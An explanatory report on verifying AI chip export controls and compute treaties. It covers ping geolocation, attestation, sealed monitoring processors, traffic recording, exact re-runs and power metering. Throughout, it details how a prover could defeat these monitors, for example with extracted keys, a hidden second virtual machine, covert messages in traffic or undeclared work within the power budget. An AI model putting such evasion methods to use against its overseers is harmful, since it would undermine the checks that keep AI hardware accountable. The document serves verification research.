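Avellar and Grunewald warn that an evader could also shorten the delay by using private fibre and fast connections. Because internet traffic takes detours, a verifier might assume that signals cover only 100 km per millisecond and conclude from a 5 ms round trip that a chip is within 250 km. If the smuggler has a straight private line, the chip could be 500 km away. The check guarantees a maximum distance only if the verifier assumes the fastest possible route. Microwave links carry signals at almost 300 km per millisecond, which would raise the limit for a 5 ms round trip to about 750 km.

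The time the chip takes to sign has to count as travel time too. If signing takes 2 ms, subtracting it would give a tighter limit of 300 km, but someone who had copied the key onto a faster computer could sign sooner and use the time saved to hide extra distance.

### What has to be trusted

A ping locates the key used to answer it, so it locates the chip only if the key has never left the chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that someone with physical access to a chip could potentially extract its key. A computer in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen, with the reply times expected of a chip in Malaysia. They propose identifying chips by tiny physical differences between them, and their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. To replace keys, the method would have to work on hundreds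 of thousands of chips.

How well the key is protected depends on where the signing happens. CSET considered signing in software, in firmware (the chip's built-in software) and in hardware, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critique of location tracking. Software is the cheapest and least secure option, while hardware is the most secure but can't be added to chips that customers already have. CSET recommended firmware. Some export-controlled chips lack the trusted execution environment that would hold the key.

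The R Street Institute overstates the problem when it objects that giving this protected area a route to the network would defeat its purpose, which is to keep other people's software out. A channel that accepts a random number and returns a signature exposes much less than a general connection, and Avellar and Grunewald specify a limited interface of this kind. Any new interface can still contain mistakes, though, and a mistake in this one would be on every chip that received the update.

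The landmark servers also have to be trustworthy, because an attacker who controls one can report a false time. CSET wants a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, to run them, because a chip company has a commercial interest in not finding diverted chips. Estimates of the number of servers needed range from 39 to 500. The R Street Institute notes that attackers could flood the servers with traffic or tamper with network delays. The operator would have to distinguish such an attack from a mass disappearance of chips.

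The registry may be the hardest part, because a measured location is of little use unless the verifier knows where the chip should be, and that changes with each resale. If every new owner had to report its own chips, the registry would rely on smugglers to report their own smuggling. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) therefore recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip belongs through every resale. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that a registry could cover re-exports everywhere, because it would need the cooperation of foreign governments and resellers.

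### Ping checks against the alternatives

A September 2026 CSET report by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen sorts the ways to locate a chip into five families: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings, and inferring a chip's position from the networks it connects to. The report assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping checks met all four criteria. All the others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

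Avellar and Grunewald rated several of the same methods by how effective they would be, and were more generous:

| Method | Avellar and Grunewald's rating | CSET's four criteria | A way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit the data centre | High | Met | Dummy servers with copied labels |
| Auditors watch by video | Medium | Not met | AI-generated video in place of the live feed |
| Owner posts randomly chosen chips to an embassy or consulate | High | Not met | Replicas, or serial numbers moved to other chips |
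| Chips answer pings | High | Met | Extracted keys or compromised servers |

Avellar and Grunewald disagree with CSET most about posting chips. In their version, an owner would have 24–48 hours to send in particular chips, too little time to get them back from China. They think the disruption would be small because data centres already replace broken chips. In one study of 1,056 GPUs, about 0.45% a year needed physical replacement. Avellar and Grunewald count a method as useful if it makes cheating more expensive, even if a determined smuggler could beat it, whereas CSET ruled out methods with security weaknesses. An embassy could reduce the problem of replicas by plugging in each chip and checking its signature.

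CSET compared the two methods that qualified, physical inspections and pings, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections didn't find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

The cost structure helps explain this lopsided result. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, even the higher server figure comes to $12.50 per chip per year. Adding another data centre costs very little, whereas inspectors have to travel to each site and return later.

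The ten million scenarios vary the assumptions of one model, and they show that the ranking is robust to those assumptions. They can't show how smugglers would respond to a system that nobody has yet imposed on them, and Feldgoise says the amount of smuggling it would deter is "unknowable". CSET itself concludes that location checks have significant shortcomings, which it thinks have received too little attention, and that their main uses are to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs. It would reserve physical inspections for following up those leads.

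### Which smugglers a ping would stop

Location checks work well against ordinary resellers. The trick alleged in the Super Micro case, using dummy servers with copied labels, would have failed because a dummy server can't sign a random number. If chips sold to a company in Malaysia never respond from there, BIS could also find out quickly, before it approves the next shipment and while the company still exists.

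However, a chip can't respond to a ping until someone installs it and connects it to a network, so pings can't detect diversion on a ship or in a warehouse as it happens. The registry would need a deadline for each new chip's first report. US authorities have used a cruder method for suspicious shipments, hiding tracking devices among the goods, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

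Pings would also do little about the chips already in China. Their owners have no reason to install new firmware or connect to an American server.

A state with a laboratory that can open chips might extract their keys and use them to answer location checks from somewhere else. Since each chip has its own key, this could be worthwhile for a small, important cluster but would be a slow way to get 450,000 chips past the checks.

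A government that only wants to use the chips may not need to extract their keys, because it can disconnect the chips. Extracting keys becomes worthwhile when the government wants its front company to look honest and keep buying.

**Chips kept offline.** A chip's silence is therefore a very important sign of possible smuggling, but legally held chips can also be silent because they are broken, in storage, or in data centres that their owners have isolated from the internet for security. At the 0.45% replacement rate, about 4,500 of a million chips would fail each year. If smugglers took 200,000 of the million, silence would be strong evidence of smuggling, but if they took 500, the smuggled chips would be a small minority of the silent ones. BIS could narrow the list by asking owners to hand in failed chips, as in the scheme for posting chips to embassies.

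Someone has to visit an isolated data centre to check that its chips are there. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says the Act allows on-site audits for this reason. A state-run facility in China would not let auditors in, and in that case a location check could only identify the last buyer who was supposed to have the chips.

A location check can't detect a banned company that rents chips abroad over the internet, because the chips don't move. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a May 2025 opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running an American company's cloud service or training a model for an intermediary tied to China.

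The US government has addressed this with a separate rule. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also considers where a customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, which makes it harder to rent computing power through a subsidiary. The rule also adds licence requirements for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exemption for many American-owned buyers.

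To enforce the rule, BIS has to know who the customer is and how much computing power it receives. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking buyers' ownership and auditing how much capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. They rate both measures as only moderately effective. Ownership checks work before a sale but don't reveal what happens later. If Megaspeed's chips are all in Southeast Asia, the remaining doubts are about its owners and customers, and pinging the chips can't resolve those doubts.

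### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House of Representatives. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version in March 2026. That version defines a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism" and lists examples. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) counts about four options, including ping checks and periodic on-site audits. The Commerce Department would choose among them and could require only one.

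So the Act does not have to lead to ping checks. If Commerce chose audits, the word "periodic" would allow predictable visits. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that owners could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. The alleged Super Micro scheme suggests this worry is realistic, although Commerce could fix the problem by ordering random visits.

The committee's version gives Commerce up to a year after the Act becomes law to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill. Transformer reports that major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years, so either deadline favours firmware over new hardware. The requirement would apply whenever someone exports a covered chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable",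 but the passage sets no figure for how reliable it must be.

The bill also can't be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, according to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, so a chip that turned up in China would keep working. This addresses some of the Chinese government's and Nvidia's fears about remote shutdown, but BIS would only receive a report and would then have to investigate a reseller abroad, which is slow. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes something the Act wouldn't require, a chip that would use the 5G mobile network to check its location and act against non-compliant devices itself.

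On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose agreement the bill needed, approved adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. A senior House Republican released the defence bill's text on 8 December, and the House could vote on it that same week. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Citing a former White House official, they report that it would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require licences for remote access.

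The chip industry opposed the Act for most of this time. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review first. In March 2026 the association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Companies also fear that foreign customers will distrust chips that report to the US government and will buy from Huawei instead.

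Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the Act, gives a different account of what Nvidia thinks. He told *MIT Technology Review* that the company's representatives answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put it in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Foster is not a neutral witness, but Nvidia's products support his account. Researchers had already built a basic version for Nvidia's H100, and on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence, covered more than 100,000 GPUs.

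The claim that location checks are infeasible is therefore hard to defend, though it is still partly true that they are untested. Fleet Intelligence began as an optional tool, which smugglers have no reason to install. Nvidia now says it will require the tool for companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs, including some that would rather not have it. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not given a start date or said what will happen to an operator that refuses.

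## Can an owner who cheats be caught inside a declared data centre?

A location check can confirm that a chip is in the right building, but not what it is doing there. A prover that wants to break a limit on training could leave every chip where the verifier expects it and lie about the work. A verifier with modest equipment now has a good chance of catching false claims about running a finished model. Work that the prover doesn't declare is much harder to detect.

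### Four subgoals and six layers

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals, each of which is a claim to check:

- The declared work is what the prover says it is.
- The declared work obeys the rule.
- The declared clusters did no large-scale work that is missing from the declarations.
- The prover has no undeclared clusters.

The first three apply inside a declared data centre, and they need different evidence. To check whether declared work obeys the rule, someone has to test the prover's models and data, for example for banned biological sequences, without letting the verifier copy them. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on a small "trusted cluster". The verifier supplies and guards the computers, while the prover guards the room around them and lets out only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail".

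They propose six layers of verification:

1. security features built into the AI chips
2. taps on the network that connects the chips
3. sensors that measure power use and other physical signals, together with re-runs of sampled work
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence agencies

Each layer, if fully built, would cover all four subgoals, so it could in principle verify an agreement alone. Using several layers is safer, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three layers would each catch a given violation 60% of the time. If their failures are independent, the prover would get past all three 6.4% of the time (0.4³). But if all three depend on the same guard, bribing that guard could defeat them all.

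Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent". That is fair for a chip's log and a whistleblower, since they have almost nothing in common. Network taps and power meters are less independent because they sit in the same building and need protection from the same people.

Some layers also make others harder to evade. To defeat the features in a chip, a state might need engineers to find a flaw, technicians to tamper with the hardware, or factory staff to alter the design, and any of them could reveal the plan. One interviewee with chip manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people at the company would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it needs several rounds of approval.

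### The covert adversary

How good these checks have to be depends on how much the prover is willing to risk. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) assumes a covert adversary, which exploits any gap in the checks but complies when the monitoring makes detection likely. The term comes from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, and describes a party between one that always follows the rules and one that cheats regardless of the risk.

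Cankaya applies it to agreements between rival nations, and it suits them well. Neither side trusts the other, so a scheme that relies on honesty would be useless. But each side joined because it wanted the other's restraint, and would probably lose that if caught cheating. The verifier can therefore check a random sample instead of making cheating impossible, as long as the prover thinks the sample will probably expose a violation.

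The evidence also has to be hard to explain away. If a computer sometimes gives a slightly different answer when it repeats a calculation, a prover caught with a mismatch can blame the machine. A covert adversary will look for this kind of excuse before it cheats. The assumption that the adversary is covert fails for a state that no longer minds being caught.

### Asking the chip what it ran

The on-chip layer relies on attestation, a chip's signed report of the software it has loaded. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide to running AI models inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), assumes an attacker who controls every machine and network outside the TEE. But it adopts a commercial standard of success from an industry group, which is to make an attack on the TEE no longer "economically or logically viable". That might deter a dishonest employee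 of a cloud company, but a state that expects a decisive advantage from a secret model can afford to continue.

A matching report can also mislead if the fingerprint doesn't cover everything that affects how the program behaves, including its settings. For example, if the fingerprint omits a setting that turns off logging, the prover can change that setting and the fingerprint will still match. According to Gloria Z, an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised such omissions. They may be the most likely way for attestation to fail, and an attacker who finds one doesn't have to break any cryptography.

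Someone also has to confirm that the approved program came from the source code that the inspectors read. If the prover compiles the program, it could add code that they never saw. To prevent this, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same code separately and compares the results. The verifier also has to keep its list of approved programs up to date, or the prover could load an old version with a known flaw.

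The biggest gap is that attestation covers one protected environment, and a machine can run several. Gloria Z points out that an operator could show the verifier a compliant virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on part of a real one) and start a second, unmonitored one beside it. The first has no information about the second.

To close this gap, Baker and colleagues propose using secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software then controls everything else that runs, so it could sign a certificate for every job and prevent the prover from deleting any certificate. Developers have released a limited version of such certificates, but the complete version exists only as an outline and would also have to recognise model weights and data that the prover has disguised.

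Someone with physical access to a machine may also be able to recover its secret keys by interfering with the hardware or observing it closely. All these schemes depend on the chip giving accurate reports about itself and on the manufacturer keeping its signing keys safe.

### Is hardware auditability the larger problem?

Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with TEEs is that nobody outside the manufacturer can check whether a closed chip works as documented. A verifier who relies on such a chip has to trust its maker instead of the data centre's owner, and a treaty can hardly depend on makers that are all based in one country. Researchers also keep finding flaws in TEEs. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's technologies for confidential computing and roots of trust. Gloria Z doesn't take a high count as proof that the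 approach is broken, because complex systems always have bugs and engineers can work through them.

Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish open designs for the security-critical parts of chips, and some of these designs are already in commercial products. But an open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of ways to check chips during design and manufacture, which found no single technique good enough against a highly capable adversary.

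Acting on what an audit finds is also expensive. Engineers can repair some faults in built-in software, but not a fault in the silicon. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The strongest other candidate for the biggest problem is completeness, meaning whether the declarations include all the work. Gloria Z's own ranking of the difficulties gives this view some support. She places completeness among the problems with no settled design, along with the question of who should issue the chips' keys, whereas she thinks the problem of open chip designs has a clear solution that takes effort and political will.

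Auditability is still the first priority for any scheme in which AI chips report on themselves. Secure boot could solve much of the completeness problem, but only on a chip whose design both sides have been able to check. The alternative is to monitor the AI chip with a simpler device instead of relying on its own reports.

### A second processor in a sealed box

The flexHEG separates the two jobs by sealing a monitoring processor in an enclosure with the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues place this "guarantee processor" between the chip and the outside world, where it can read all data and instructions going in and out. It signs statements about what it has observed. Devices can combine their statements, so a cluster of thousands could certify that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP without revealing the exact number.

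The enclosure surrounds both processors and the memory. If its sensors detect tampering, the device erases its secrets, including the key it uses to sign statements. An optional response also destroys the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which partly addresses the worry about sabotage.

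Baker and colleagues see a general advantage in separate devices, because a simpler processor is easier to audit than an AI chip and its designers don't have to trade security for speed. But the strongest versions have to intercept all communication between chips, which requires redesigning hardware that is often proprietary or built into the same package as the AI chip. Devices further from the chip are easier to install but observe less.

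The design depends on the enclosure resisting a state that has the device in its own building. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they have only a design, with no test results. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against well-resourced physical attackers, possibly including states, among the open challenges for all hardware of this kind. Both sides would also have to monitor the supply chain well enough to trust every enclosure and processor it produces.

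There is also a political drawback. The devices could require a software update every three months or so and block the chip if it doesn't arrive. This would keep their security current, but whoever signs the updates could shut down the chips by withholding one.

### Recording what goes in and out

Cankaya and colleagues avoid sealed boxes and shared processors by recording a data centre's traffic at the point where it enters and leaves. In their design, the process works like this:

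1. A gateway removes the outer encryption from incoming traffic.
2. The recording device rewrites the parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message, such as its timing and some of the numbers in its header. The two sides generate the random replacements together, so that neither can choose them.
3. The device computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, and sends it to the verifier. An optical splitter lets the prover confirm that nothing else goes with it.
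4. The prover stores the original data.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the prover has to produce the matching data for checks in a secure facility.

Any change to the data would change its hash, so the prover can't rewrite the record after learning which parts the verifier wants to see. The verifier holds only hashes and learns nothing about customers' conversations or the model. The same process runs in reverse for outgoing traffic.

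Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. Most of the difficulty lies outside the device. The design assumes that guards and inspections stop data from leaving any other way, such as through a hidden cable, by radio or on a drive that someone carries out. If this assumption fails, the record may be accurate but still omit the data that matters.

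The gateway blocks the results of secret work but not the work itself. A prover could train a forbidden model and use it inside the building, perhaps to design a better one. Cankaya and colleagues note that taps on the internal network could capture the calculations directly, and they plan to describe the taps separately.

A prover can also hide messages inside ordinary content. The design doesn't limit hidden messages in users' requests, which are free-form text, so a prover could send instructions for a secret job in what looks like a customer's question. Outgoing answers are easier to control because a model's output should follow from its input. If the verifier can reproduce each answer exactly, it can detect any change the prover makes.

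### Running the work again

Exact reproduction used to look impractical because of rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding a second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A GPU splits large sums into many parts, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the GPU is handling at once.

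Auditors have therefore accepted answers that approximately match. This tolerance lets an owner cheat in some ways, such as hiding messages in small variations or processing undeclared requests alongside declared ones.

Cankaya showed that most of this variation is predictable. Using unmodified software on Nvidia GPUs, he got results identical to the last bit whenever he fixed the conditions, even on different cards of the same model. The exceptions came from certain routines for compressed models, because these routines add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

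To reproduce an answer, the verifier needs a record of the exact chip model, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions, and how many requests the chips processed together at each step. Only the number of requests changes while the AI model is running, and recording it takes one number per step. An earlier method made the results the same regardless of how many requests were processed together, but it slowed the AI model by about 20%.

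The verifier doesn't need the same chips as the owner. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how several Nvidia GPUs round each number. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the program's results for one type of block in the model exactly matched the output of four GPUs. For the more complicated attention block, it matched all 71 million intermediate numbers at a length of 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes).

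Imitating a GPU on server processors is slow, but a verifier needs to check only a sample of requests. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 typical requests a day would take about three server processors, and checking 32,000 very long ones would take about 275. Imitating the GPU would multiply both figures by at least ten, but the total would still be very small compared with an AI data centre.

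Exact matching can also expose some undeclared work. If the prover adds a secret request to a declared group, the group's size changes, and this often changes the rounding in the declared answers. But Cankaya found that the effect disappears when a model reads prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, and that neighbouring group sizes sometimes give the same results when the model writes its answer. Some newer software, including software from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, removes the effect. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software in which group size affects the rounding.

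The results apply only to running finished models on Nvidia hardware. Training uses additional routines that may add numbers in an unpredictable order. Leading developers already prefer predictable alternatives, but nobody has yet shown the same exact matching for a training run, which is a serious gap for a treaty that limits training.

### The arithmetic of random checks

If 1% of a prover's claims are false and a check always exposes a false claim, 299 checks give just over a 95% chance of finding at least one. This follows from the sampling formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the share of claims that are false and *k* is the number of checks.

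The total number of claims hardly matters, provided it is much larger than the sample. If 1% of the claims are false, the verifier needs 299 checks to be 95% confident of finding a false one, whether the prover has made a million claims or a billion. For 99% confidence it needs 459. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed for 95% confidence is about three divided by the share of claims that are false.

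If each check has only a 50% chance of exposing a false claim, the chance that a random check exposes cheating falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the verifier needs 598 checks instead of 299 to be as likely to catch the prover. Repeating the checks each month makes detection more likely. A prover who falsifies 1% of its claims for three months, and faces a fresh set of 299 perfect checks each month, has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of escaping detection.

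All of this works only if the lie is on the list from which the verifier draws its sample. Suppose the prover makes a million true claims and also runs 10,000 jobs that it never mentions. None of the claims is false, so *p* is zero, and so is the chance of detection, even if the verifier re-runs every claimed job. Re-running a job only shows that the claimed calculation gives the claimed answer, not what else the chips did.

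An agreement can make it riskier to leave a secret job off the list by requiring the prover to account for all of its chips' time. The prover then has to claim falsely that the chips were idle or that a declared job took longer than it did. To check either claim, the verifier needs an independent measure of how busy the chips were.

### Cheaper proofs that the right model ran

A verifier could ask for a mathematical proof that the prover ran a job correctly, instead of re-running it. Full cryptographic proofs cover every step, which makes them very slow. One system takes about 15 minutes to prove a single answer from a model with 13 billion parameters.

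*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks only a few steps of a neural network's calculation. The network calculates in layers, and each unit's value depends on values in the layer before. The prover first commits to all these values, so that it can't change them later. The verifier then picks an output unit at random and checks its value against the units that feed into it. It repeats the check on one of those units, and so on back to the input.

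Checking the whole path matters because, in their experiments, the inconsistencies from using the wrong model tended to appear only in the later layers, so a check on a single random unit could easily miss them. A path also ends at the input, which the prover can't alter.

The method cut the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. Anchuri and colleagues tested it on ResNet-18, which classifies images, and Llama-2-7B, a language model. It caught every substitute model that behaved very differently from the original, and several natural attempts to forge the intermediate values failed.

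The guarantee rests on an observed statistical pattern that two models which give very different answers also have different internal values. Nobody in these tests managed to forge values that hid the difference, but a cleverer forger might. The formal guarantee covers only a substitute that behaves substantially differently from the declared model, so a prover might be able to run a slightly modified version undetected. The proofs also reveal some of the model's internal values, which a state would be reluctant to show a rival.

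The method was designed to let customers check that a cloud company is running the model they paid for. Under a treaty, it could confirm many declared answers with little computation, leaving exact re-runs for a smaller sample. Like re-runs, it can't reveal jobs that the prover never declared.

### How much a power meter can miss

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter seems a natural way to detect undeclared work. The meter can be placed outside the chips, where the prover's software can't affect it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, which Baker co-wrote, tested how well this would work against a prover trying to hide such work. The study assumes that the meter's readings haven't been falsified and that the declared work really ran.

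The verifier doesn't know how much energy each operation used. On an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, a 25-fold difference. Most of the difference came from the number format, with 32-bit calculations using far more energy than 8-bit ones. The values mattered too, because multiplying zeros takes less energy than multiplying varied numbers. The prover controls both the format and the values, and can use the energy it saves on declared work to run undeclared work.

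Two things limit the hidden work. It has to fit within the energy that the verifier can't account for, and within the time that the declared work leaves free. The study expresses the result as β, the largest amount of hidden computation that the meter can't rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format:

β = min(*s* × *h* + *b*, *γ* × (1 − *h*))

Here *h* is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The slope *s* is the uncertainty in the energy used per declared operation, divided by the energy used by the hidden operation that needs the least. The term *b* allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power, and *γ* is how much faster the hidden format runs than the declared one.

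If the verifier has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, *s* is about 2.14 and *b* about 0.26. Hidden 8-bit work runs twice as fast, so *γ* is 2. The prover can hide the most work by declaring 42% use. The energy limit is then 2.14 × 0.42 + 0.26, or about 1.16, and the time limit is 2 × 0.58, also 1.16. The meter therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's normal capacity, which can exceed 100% because the hidden operations are faster.

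This is an upper limit that no real job may be able to reach, so the researchers also built an actual cheat. They compared an honest job with one that did the same declared work on numbers that take less energy to process. The cheating job spent the energy it saved on secret calculations, so both jobs used the same total energy. Its hidden work was equal to 41% of the machine's capacity. The true worst case for the A100 is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

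A verifier with more information can do better:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work the meter can't rule out |
|---|---|
| The meter reading and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at the clock speed the prover used | 0.34 |
| Also that the hidden work resembles one of two AI workloads that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
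| Also that the chip stayed warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 |

The improvement to 0.34 depends on knowing the chips' clock speed, because speed affects voltage and voltage affects energy. If the verifier re-runs the work without knowing the speed, the limit stays at around 1. The study found no deployable way to read the clock without trusting the prover, although an antenna beside the rack might eventually work. The next row of the table relies on an assumption about what the prover wants to run, which is weaker than a measurement.

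Even 0.059 is a high limit. In the earlier treaty case with 100,000 accelerators, hidden work on 1% of them was enough to matter, and this limit is about six times higher. The comparison is rough because the measurements cover only single A100s and there is no formula for a whole facility. The energy readings also came from the chip's own counter, whereas readings from an outside meter would need correcting for losses in the power supply and cooling system. Results for newer chips could be quite different.

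A verifier couldn't treat a declared use of 42% as evidence of cheating either, because large training runs often achieve about 40% of their chips' top speed. A real prover might not be able to fill all the remaining time with undeclared work, since some of it is spent waiting for data.

Power measurement alone is therefore a poor way to detect small amounts of hidden work. It could still limit large violations, and unlike re-runs, it provides a signal from work that the prover never declared.

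### Making tampering show

A prover could defeat any of these devices by secretly opening the enclosure, bypassing the gateway or replacing the meter. Perfect protection is probably unattainable. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had got hold of.

Tamper-evident devices only have to leave traces for an inspector to find, so the calculation for random checks applies here too. If the prover has to open 1% of the devices to hide enough work, an inspector who examines 299 at random has a 95% chance of examining at least one that was opened. In a cluster with 100,000 devices, 299 is about 0.3% of the total.

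A flexHEG extends this idea to remote inspection by erasing its key when it detects tampering. The device can then no longer sign anything, so the verifier can tell that something has happened without visiting. But chips also break on their own, so the verifier would need to examine a sample of the dead devices. Otherwise, a prover could pass off failed tampering attempts as ordinary faults.

Tamper evidence is useful even if no chip can resist a state for ever, because it only has to reveal tampering. It helps much less with auditability, because a chip with intact seals could still have a back door added at the factory, and some ways of observing a chip leave no marks.

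### People who might talk

The remaining layers depend on staff, and large AI projects need many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centres.

A whistleblower programme could let employees see some of what their employer has declared, so they could tell if it was false. Inspectors could meet them regularly in person, which would make it harder for a state to silence someone unnoticed. Rewards and anonymous reporting might encourage more employees to speak. Interviews could also expose cheating when employees try to hide it but give inconsistent accounts. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the prover's cooperation.

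A violation is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. If each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of revealing it, the chance of exposure is about 10% with five people and 64% with 50, and exposure is almost certain with 300. The 2% figure is invented, and the real one could be much lower because a state would choose its accomplices carefully and watch them.

AI may also reduce the number of people a secret project needs. Baker and colleagues expect some humans to remain, such as managers and maintenance staff. They suggest that developers might have to train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that training, but that person would be another potential witness.

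These programmes need little new technology, so governments could start them long before the hardware is ready. They are also one of the few ways to learn about undeclared work.

| Threat | Assurance | Mechanism | Trusted component | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prover runs unapproved software | "This chip loaded this program" | TEE attestation | The chip and its maker's signing keys | A second, unmonitored virtual machine; hardware that outsiders can't audit |
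| The prover breaks a limit or misreports a chip's use | "These chips stayed within the rule" | FlexHEG | The guarantee processor, enclosure and supply chain | No enclosure yet shown to resist a state |
| The prover sends out the results of secret work | "The record includes everything that left" | Recording of all traffic in and out | Guards and inspections that leave no other exit | Secret work whose results stay inside |
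| The prover lies about declared answers | "This calculation gives this exact answer" | Bit-exact re-runs of a random sample | The verifier's computers and a record fixed in advance | Undeclared work; training; chips other than Nvidia's |
| The prover substitutes a different model | "This answer came from the declared model" | Lightweight proofs of inference | The correct weights, and a statistical pattern seen in tests | Similar models; better forgeries; some loss of secrecy |
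| The prover runs extra work beside declared work | "The total matches the declarations" | Power measurement | The meter, and proof that the declared work ran | Hidden work of at least 41% of capacity on an A100 if the verifier has only the meter and the declared format |
| The prover tampers with the monitoring devices | "Nobody has opened these devices" | Tamper-evident seals and random inspections | The inspectors and an untampered device for comparison | Back doors from the factory; attacks that leave no trace |
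| Staff conspire to hide a violation | "Nobody involved has reported or revealed a violation" | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | People's willingness to talk, or inability to lie well | Small, loyal teams that rely on AI |

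## Can undeclared data centres be found, and at what size?

Checks inside declared data centres cover only sites the verifier knows about, so a prover with a secret second site could pass all of them. Satellites and public records can reveal most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity if the owners don't try to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to find, and a state that tries to hide a site might succeed even at 10,000 or more.

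### What gives a data centre away

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually visible from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its public database of AI data centres lists three features to look for in satellite images: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Together they distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory, and they also indicate its size. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated that they could remove 210.5 MW of heat, which almost exactly matched a permit document.

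Epoch AI usually starts looking for a data centre after a tip. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Air-pollution permits also help, because American companies normally need them to run backup diesel generators, but a government would be unlikely to publish one for a secret site.

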